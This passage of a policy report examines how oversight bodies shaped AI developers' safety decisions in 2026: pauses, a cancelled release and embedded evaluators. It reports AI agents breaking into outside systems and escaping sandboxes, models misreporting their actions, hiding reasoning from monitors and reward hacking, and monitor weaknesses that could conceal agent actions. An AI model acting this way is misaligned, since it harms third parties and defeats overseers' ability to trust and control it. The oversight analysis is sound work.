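Even then, it will be hard to tell which companies have complied. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. As with Responsible Care, careless companies could claim the same credential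 as careful ones.

It isn't fair to compare the speed of the two responses, because Anthropic could switch off a model in an evening, while a working audit takes months. The Fable 5 order also shows that force can make a company act quickly, but it doesn't show that the action was right. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government took one product away from its users and left much of the danger in place.

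Anthropic had no real choice but to comply with the order, and it withdrew its newest models within hours, even though it disagreed with the decision and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. No oversight body without enforcement power is known to have made a developer do anything comparable over the developer's objections.

### How credible are the threats now?

An executive who receives a warning in December 2026 has to guess what might happen if she ignores it. A broad federal law looks unlikely in the next two years. The administration has repeatedly rejected such a law in favour of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Accord's signatories conceded only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law.

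Congress has proposals to work with. Crowell & Moring describe the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and third-party evaluation, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they will find it much easier to issue subpoenas than to pass a law that Trump opposes.

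#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around February 1, 2027. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and says existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's charter includes an instruction to avoid overregulation.

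Clayton is firmer about incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. On October 17, Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that his group was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He added that companies were responsible if their products hacked somebody's website.

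The Force has also issued a statement calling prompt reporting and repair a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, it named no penalty for companies that don't comply and no way of checking whether they do. A task force can't create a legal duty by declaring one, so compliance is voluntary for now.

Companies will probably comply with most of the requirements even without a threat of binding action. Reporting is a small burden compared with withholding a model, and OpenAI has said in London and Sydney that it would accept compulsory reporting. Because Clayton opposes a pause, the Force gives an executive much less reason to delay a launch.

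#### The FTC and the states

The FTC has real legal powers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Force, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and the companies to produce documents.

The FTC can turn a voluntary promise into something closer to a legal duty. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a particular danger and then skips the test, the commission can argue that it deceived them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. A deception case also doesn't help when a company openly releases a dangerous model and has promised nothing. Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules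 that keep out competitors, so he is unlikely to use the investigation to push for new rules.

State action is probably the more credible threat in the United States. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and New York's RAISE Act both mainly punish harm or concealment, which gives companies a reason to repair flaws and report incidents. They have less bearing on a launch that might go wrong but hasn't yet.

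Some legal threats, such as antitrust suits, discourage restraint. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards, but Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. King and Lenox noted a similar problem in the chemical industry, where antitrust rules limited how far competitors could punish one another for breaking a shared code. An industry may therefore need the government's permission to use peer pressure.

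#### Britain

The British threat to legislate has lost some of its force. In July 2024, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, and Britain still has no such law. The select committee's report of November 2026 gave ministers a detailed proposal, which should make a bill more likely. But when Burnham appealed to the companies twelve days later, he still relied on their cooperation.

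A British law would also cost an American developer less than a federal one, because the most Britain could do is shut the developer out of the British market. Ministers who are negotiating to keep AISI's access to new models are reluctant to threaten that. Britain's threat is therefore weak on both of Segerson and Miceli's criteria, the probability of legislation and the cost of complying with it. A developer might make a repair to avoid such a law, but it would have little reason to give up a profitable release.

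### When a request becomes coercion

Requests may work better with a threat behind them, but the First Amendment limits the threats American officials can use to suppress speech. The leading case on this limit concerns a body with no power to punish anyone.

In 1956, Rhode Island created the Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members read books and magazines, and wrote to distributors about those they considered unsuitable for people under 18. The commission could not ban a book or fine a bookseller. But in its letters, it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, usually mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general, and noted that the local police had its list of unsuitable titles. A police officer then typically visited the distributor to ask what he had done in response.

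One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. It stopped selling the listed titles and returned its unsold copies to the publishers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had set up an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. The wholesaler was legally free to ignore the letters, but the Court observed that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The commission got everything it asked for because police and prosecutors backed it.

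The Supreme Court applied the same rule to a regulator with plenty of formal power in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. The gun-rights group alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she privately told executives of the Lloyd's insurance market that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. She could criticise the group harshly and enforce insurance law, but she couldn't threaten insurers with enforcement to punish the group's advocacy. An appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was nonetheless immune from paying damages, so even a victim with a valid claim may recover little.

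Officials may still ask a company to change its practices, as a case about Amazon shows. In 2021, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon to complain that its search results promoted a book containing COVID-19 misinformation, and asked it to review its algorithms. The book's authors sued. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court sided with Warren because, as a single senator, she had no power to penalise Amazon and had threatened no specific consequence.

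Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at an official's tone, her authority over the company, whether the company understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. An official coerces a company when she makes it expect government punishment for refusing, rather than giving it reasons and leaving it free to disagree.

By this standard, most of the oversight in earlier sections is plainly lawful. American testers can publish a damning result, and a city councillor can ask a company to promise not to release a model. Legislators can say that they will vote for a law if companies don't improve. An official takes a much greater legal risk if she hints that an investigation will be dropped once a company withdraws a model whose answers she dislikes.

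What the official wants the company to change also matters. An official who asks a developer to stop a model from expressing a political opinion resembles the Rhode Island commission, but one who asks it to fix a safeguard against hacking can say that she is concerned with dangerous conduct, not speech. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

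The White House's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 is a harder case than Warren's letter. OpenAI could reasonably have inferred a threat even if nobody made one, because the request came so soon after the Fable 5 order. But the officials said they were concerned about cyberattacks, and OpenAI complied without suing.

Outsiders who object to such a request will struggle to challenge it in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs objected to officials pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw out the case because they hadn't shown that the government's pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the alleged harm. That is hard to show when officials and companies deal with each other in private, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes them doing over frontier-model rules.

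Officials can lower the legal risk by putting a request in writing, attaching the evidence, and keeping it separate from any investigation of the same company. This would also make the request more convincing to an executive who wants to check the facts. But it removes some of the pressure that makes an informal request from a powerful government effective.

Commenting on the Fable 5 order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". An informal request gives a company even less protection than that order did, because there is no formal decision to appeal.

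## Which costly safety decisions changed in 2026, and what moved them?

In June 2026, two Anthropic models came off the market by US government order, and OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request. Over the next three months, developers made five other costly decisions that no official is known to have demanded. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release, Anthropic suspended some tests and training, and Meta delayed a model. Legislators were drafting bills and testers were publishing alarming results at the time, but the timing alone doesn't show that oversight caused these decisions.

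Attribution means judging whether an oversight body's action caused a company's decision or merely came before it. Four questions help:

1. **Did the oversight body act first?** A hearing is unlikely to have caused a pause that began before the committee invited anyone, though companies sometimes act in anticipation.
2. **What reason did the company give at the time?** Companies like reasons that make them look responsible, so an embarrassing reason is more believable than a flattering one.
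3. **Did companies under less pressure act differently?** If they made the same decision anyway, the pressure probably wasn't decisive.
4. **Would something else explain the decision as well?** The usual candidates are an incident, a customer, a lawsuit or the company's own test.

Days after the Council threatened to go to court, SpaceX agreed to testify in New York. That agreement does well on this test, and better than any of the five decisions below.

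| Decision | Had an oversight body acted first? | Reason the company gave | What other developers did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced August 18) | Legislators had proposed bills, but METR had not yet reported | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face incident | Anthropic also paused some training | The incident, OpenAI's own tests, worried staff |
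| OpenAI halts training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | General pressure, but no known request to pause | An agent had reached the internet | No similar pause is known | The new incident |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (reported September 28) | AISI had tested its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | Meta had delayed a model | OpenAI's own tests, an unreliable product |
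| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training (disclosed August 31) | AISI reported an incident on August 4, possibly after the halt began | To contain its models after several incidents | OpenAI also paused some training | Anthropic's own incidents, OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta delays a Muse model (disclosed September 15) | No specific act is known | Safety and security concerns | OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development | Meta's own tests |

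### OpenAI's August pause

When OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, though some other research continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.)

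OpenAI's own tests then gave it another reason to slow down. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

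METR can't have caused the first shutdown, because OpenAI didn't agree to its investigation until July 29. METR published its findings on August 26, two days before the large run restarted. Its investigators may have influenced the conditions for restarting through what they told OpenAI privately, but OpenAI doesn't credit them with this in either of its posts on the pause.

Pressure from legislators is a somewhat more plausible explanation. Members of Congress introduced two bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and by August the press was discussing an AI Kill Switch Act alongside the Astra announcement, as an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office shows. A company in that position has a reason to announce a pause, but it had less reason to act on the day it found the breach, before the public knew that its agents were responsible.

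OpenAI also had to worry about losing its own researchers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of them would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its heads of ethics and of safety systems, among others. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, told Axios that researchers were alarmed because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Both men are outsiders, so this is weak evidence about what OpenAI's executives were thinking. But staff who are hard to replace can hurt a company by quitting, and most oversight bodies have no comparable leverage. These researchers also didn't need a public report to learn what had gone wrong.

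### The September pause, which has ended

On September 20, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network controls to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

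The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to September 2, but an 11-day pause ending on October 1 would have begun on September 20.

Several bodies acted within days of the breach, but all of them acted too late to have prompted the pause. The UN panel's brief is dated September 21, British MPs wrote to the companies on September 22, and the White House Accord followed on September 29. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Those incidents would have given the company a reason to fear an official reaction, but a new escape two months after the Hugging Face incident is enough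 to explain why OpenAI stopped.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before restarting, so the pause probably did some good.

Outsiders had little say over when the training pause ended. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Legislators had already questioned the company in New York, Sydney and London. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups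 that it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Why cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but release GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its own testers found that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint.

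The best evidence about the cause comes from GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI did release. AISI had found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulations far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer also found OpenAI's own report on Astra worrying, because the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones and could hide incriminating information from its visible reasoning. But Astra had done well on the company's own measures of obedience. In one test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 56% of the time and Astra never did.

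So OpenAI released the model that had improved on the company's internal tests, despite a bad result from AISI, and cancelled GPT-6.1, which had got worse on them. This suggests that the internal tests mattered more than AISI's, though AISI's result may have made OpenAI more alert to the same fault in GPT-6.1. The company also had a commercial reason to cancel. Businesses that pay for an agent to work unsupervised want to know what it has done, and GPT-6.1 sometimes misled them.

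OpenAI gave up less than the word "cancelled" implies. It kept refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November, so for customers the cancellation looked more like a delay of several weeks.

### Anthropic's pauses

After finding that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By August 31, cyber testing and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments still needed manual review or better monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

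Of the five decisions, this is the one AISI is most likely to have influenced. On August 4, AISI disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests. According to Axios, it involved 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, including attempts to invent online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic cited both this incident and its own when it explained the changes.

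But AISI contributed evidence from a test that had gone wrong, and didn't publicly ask for a pause. Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents on July 30, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the halt to outside tests followed those incidents. The halt was an odd concession to oversight, because it kept evaluators away from unreleased models while it lasted.

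Anthropic had made costly decisions before any of these incidents. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn high scores without doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic attributes these decisions to problems its own staff had noticed.

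Anthropic is describing its own good conduct here, so its account deserves some suspicion. But it also admits that it accidentally trained models on their private reasoning, which can teach them to hide that reasoning, and that reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed environments. A company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out these mistakes.

### What the other developers did

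Less is known about Meta's delay. On September 15, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, three days after Amodei had called for one. The delay supported his argument that companies can manage safety themselves. That gave him a reason to mention the delay, but it may not be why Meta held the model back.

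OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported agents escaping their test environments, and all three slowed something down. Google DeepMind faced the same British MPs and New York councillors but isn't known to have paused training. Incidents therefore explain the slowdowns better than oversight does. This comparison is rough because the companies with the worst incidents also attracted the most scrutiny, and Google may have delayed something without announcing it.

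The cause of the six-week delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is less clear. Evaluators from METR had started work inside Anthropic about six weeks before the announcement. They could have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's staff were at Anthropic because Amodei promised employee-level access in September. Altman matched the promise the same day, so rivalry with Anthropic explains his promise better than pressure from an oversight body does.

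Anthropic has largely done what it promised for one evaluator. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

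METR can publish as well as advise. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. METR has no power to stop a training run or a release.

Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, for its work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers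 they assess.

OpenAI announced a more limited programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations take part:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
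- **METR** studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.
- **Transluce** looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
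- **Goodfire** analyses models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it finds, ITPro reports.

These assessors can publish too, after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo can explain publicly what limits it worked under, which helps readers judge a reassuring report. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

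Employees don't work under those conditions. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal may have biased him, but the published terms support his account. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the programme falls short of the promise but is still welcome because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. However, California had sued OpenAI that same week, so the company was under pressure.

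Publicity and negotiation may have improved the terms at Anthropic. Days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A source told the agency that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR also had leverage, because a developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims needs an evaluator they already trust. If that explains the better terms, a body without enforcement power won something real. But giving METR information and the right to publish it was a much smaller concession for Anthropic than delaying a model would have been.

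### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company moving the other way. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but couldn't yet follow the safety procedures they required. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, makes Anthropic's decision to pause depend on its competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

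The argument has some force, because a pause by one of several leading developers delays a dangerous capability only until the next developer reaches it. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep training, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. If every developer adopted the same condition, those behind would never have to stop, and the leader would have to stop only until the others caught up.

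Anthropic still paused some training that summer, after dropping the pledge. Most likely, competition limits how long and how broadly a company will pause more than whether it pauses at all. The pauses of 2026 lasted from 11 days to several weeks, covered only some of each company's work, and ended when the company itself was satisfied. No company stopped for a year out of concern that the field as a whole was moving too fast. The pauses also let developers fix problems that would have hurt them, since agents that break into other people's systems expose them to lawsuits.

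Even short pauses and ordinary safeguards put a developer at some disadvantage. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so a rival that skipped it could run roughly 20% more model work on the same machines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke at the August 18 briefing of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to move ahead and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

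### Could a body without power coordinate a joint slowdown?

If each developer were willing to pause as long as the others did, an oversight body might not need to order anyone to pause. It would need to give each company good reason to believe that its rivals were pausing too. To avoid any company having to go first, the body could propose what to pause, for how long and after what kind of incident, ask each company privately whether it would join, and announce the pause only if all of them agreed.

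Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he agrees that the frontier needs pacing. Anthropic repeated its support for pacing when it reported on its alignment failures, because it thinks safety work has to mature faster than capabilities advance.

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg, asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The committee couldn't punish anyone, yet researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules. But they gave up only a few months of this work, and most depended on public funders who might have objected if they had refused. AI developers who paused would lose far more money to rivals, who could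 gain a lasting advantage by cheating.

A coordinating body also can't help much if a company would rather keep training while the others stop, which is the free-riding problem again. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that Meta, at least, would need persuading. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download, or that work in China, might not join.

#### Antitrust

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

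Courts also have reason to distrust industries that coordinate in the name of the public good. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

A non-binding body can't grant immunity from these rules. It can publish a recommendation and leave each company to decide alone, which is fairly safe legally but gives companies little assurance about what the others will do. It could provide the assurance a joint pause needs by collecting promises and passing them between rivals, but this creates most of the legal risk, because a court could treat the exchange as an agreement among the companies, with the body as go-between.

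Governments can remove some of that risk. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. Trump has shown no interest in using this power for a slowdown.

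#### Verification

Each company would also need to know that its rivals had stopped. Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether a data centre is training a new one or serving customers. Developers guard the evidence that would show which it is doing. Anthropic, for example, considers information about computing and training too commercially sensitive to publish.

An embedded evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might be able to check internal records and confirm that a large training run had stopped without revealing how the model works. A joint pause would require every participant to grant similar access, but OpenAI's terms were narrower and drawn up for other purposes. The participants would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release but allowed smaller-scale work,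 so a rival could reasonably object that it was too limited.

Agreeing on when to restart would be even harder. If the companies waited for proof that their models were safe, they would need reliable tests, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of how badly its models would later behave. A fixed end date would be easier to verify, but the pause could end before the problem was solved.

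## What makes a non-binding body harder to ignore?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves in 2026 what to pause and when to start again. An outside body could have had more say in those decisions, even without the power to give orders. In other fields, lawmakers have given advisory bodies the right to receive a reply, obtain evidence, or publish their findings, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these rights.

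### A reply within 56 days

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner thinks that someone should act to prevent similar deaths, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could act, such as a hospital, a government department or a company. The coroner can't order any change. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, unless the coroner allows longer, though the law sets no penalty for failing to reply. The reply must either describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing.

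*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Richards and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 of these reports from 2013 to 2022. Recipients owed 1,245 replies, but only 49% appeared on the judiciary's website. Coroners may have received others that were never posted, so the true response rate is probably higher. In 2025, the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that had not replied.

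A recipient can also reply on time and then fail to do what it promised. In July 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. The coroner wrote to the government in March 2013, under an earlier rule with the same 56-day deadline, asking it to clarify its fire-safety guidance for buildings. The minister, Eric Pickles, replied within the deadline, in May, and promised a new edition of the guidance by 2016–17. The government still hadn't published it on June 14, 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. A coroner has no power to check whether a recipient keeps its promise, and nobody else was responsible for checking.

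A similar duty would have required OpenAI to state publicly what it had changed after AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets, or why it had changed nothing. OpenAI could legally have given the second answer, but few executives would want to sign it. The deadline would have to be much shorter than the 56 days allowed for responding to a coroner, because a model can go from its final tests to public release in less time than that.

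### Checking what happened next

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates complaints about English councils. When it finds a council at fault, it recommends a remedy, typically an apology, a modest payment or a change in procedure. Councils may refuse, but by the ombudsman's own count they have carried out more than 99% of its recommendations in recent years, including those completed late.

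The ombudsman sets a date for each remedy and asks for proof, such as a copy of the apology. It publishes every council's record online. If a council refuses, the ombudsman can issue a public report that the council must formally consider, and can eventually make the council pay for a statement in a local newspaper, though few disputes get that far.

Councils have little reason to refuse a recommended remedy. The officials who approve a payment don't lose any of their own salary, and councils don't compete for customers. Councillors also need the votes of people like the one who complained, and a court can overturn a public body's refusal if the body had no good reason for it. A company, however, pays for a remedy out of its profits and may be at a disadvantage against a competitor that refuses the same request. Parliament seems to have recognised this difference, because it made the Financial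 Ombudsman Service's decisions binding on banks and insurers once the customer accepts them.

Even public bodies refuse recommendations when the cost is high enough. In March 2024, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government departments, concluded that the government had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s about a rise in their pension age. It recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each. Ministers put the possible cost at up to £10.5 billion, and in December 2024 they apologised but refused to pay. The 99% rate is therefore a good guide to how public bodies respond to small requests, but not to expensive ones.

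AISI could copy the easy part of this system by publishing how many of its recommendations each developer had adopted, declined or left unanswered. It could do this without describing any flaws that criminals could use.

### Publishing without permission

In 2001, a cooperative of employers in Wisconsin published a report comparing the performance of 24 hospitals, which had no power to veto it. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with others in the state that received their results privately or not at all. Hospitals with poor scores did more to improve when the public could see the scores than when only their own managers could.

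In a follow-up two years later, the researchers found that care had improved in the area the public report covered. The hospitals' reputations had changed, but their market share had not. The executives in Fisse and Braithwaite's work similarly described losing prestige without losing sales. The named hospitals all came from one region, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the report. Still, few studies better separate the effect of a private warning from that of a public one, and AISI delivers most of its warnings privately.

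A right to publish is worth less if the company can redact the important parts. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) reports telling the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some of the redacted material may have been legitimately secret, but readers could not check. An arbitrator trusted by both sides could settle disputes over redactions before publication, which would protect real secrets and make it harder for a company to redact findings because they are embarrassing.

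### A legal right to evidence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can't order an agency to do anything, but agencies must by law give it their records, and it can sue those that refuse. Agencies must also tell Congress within 180 days what they are doing about GAO's recommendations. In fiscal year 2023, GAO found that agencies had carried out 75% of the recommendations it had made four years earlier.

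GAO's influence comes from more than its access to evidence. Agencies must reply to its recommendations, GAO follows up for years, and it works for Congress, which sets the agencies' budgets. Its right to evidence is also limited. In 2002, GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, but a federal court dismissed the case and GAO decided not to appeal.

British AI oversight lacks even this imperfect right. Regulators can't test AI systems before release, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 announcement by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights. AISI needs the developer's consent. If AISI had a legal right to access the model, a company that expected a bad result would have to break the law to avoid the test.

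### Who pays and who appoints

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories that tested whether this arrangement corrupted the audit results. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

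Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The regulator could punish polluters, so the cut doesn't show what honest reports achieve without enforcement. The experiment also changed several things at once, and the repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the changes to auditors' pay. But the experiment gives a strong reason to distrust reports by auditors whom AI developers choose and pay, as the White House accord allows.

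Appointments can weaken a body in the same way. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) examines Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust's appointees now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, which gives it far more power than AISI or METR has. But its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. Yoshino and Lemos recommend giving an oversight body money that the company can't take back, and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can't be removed without good cause.

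### Meta's Oversight Board

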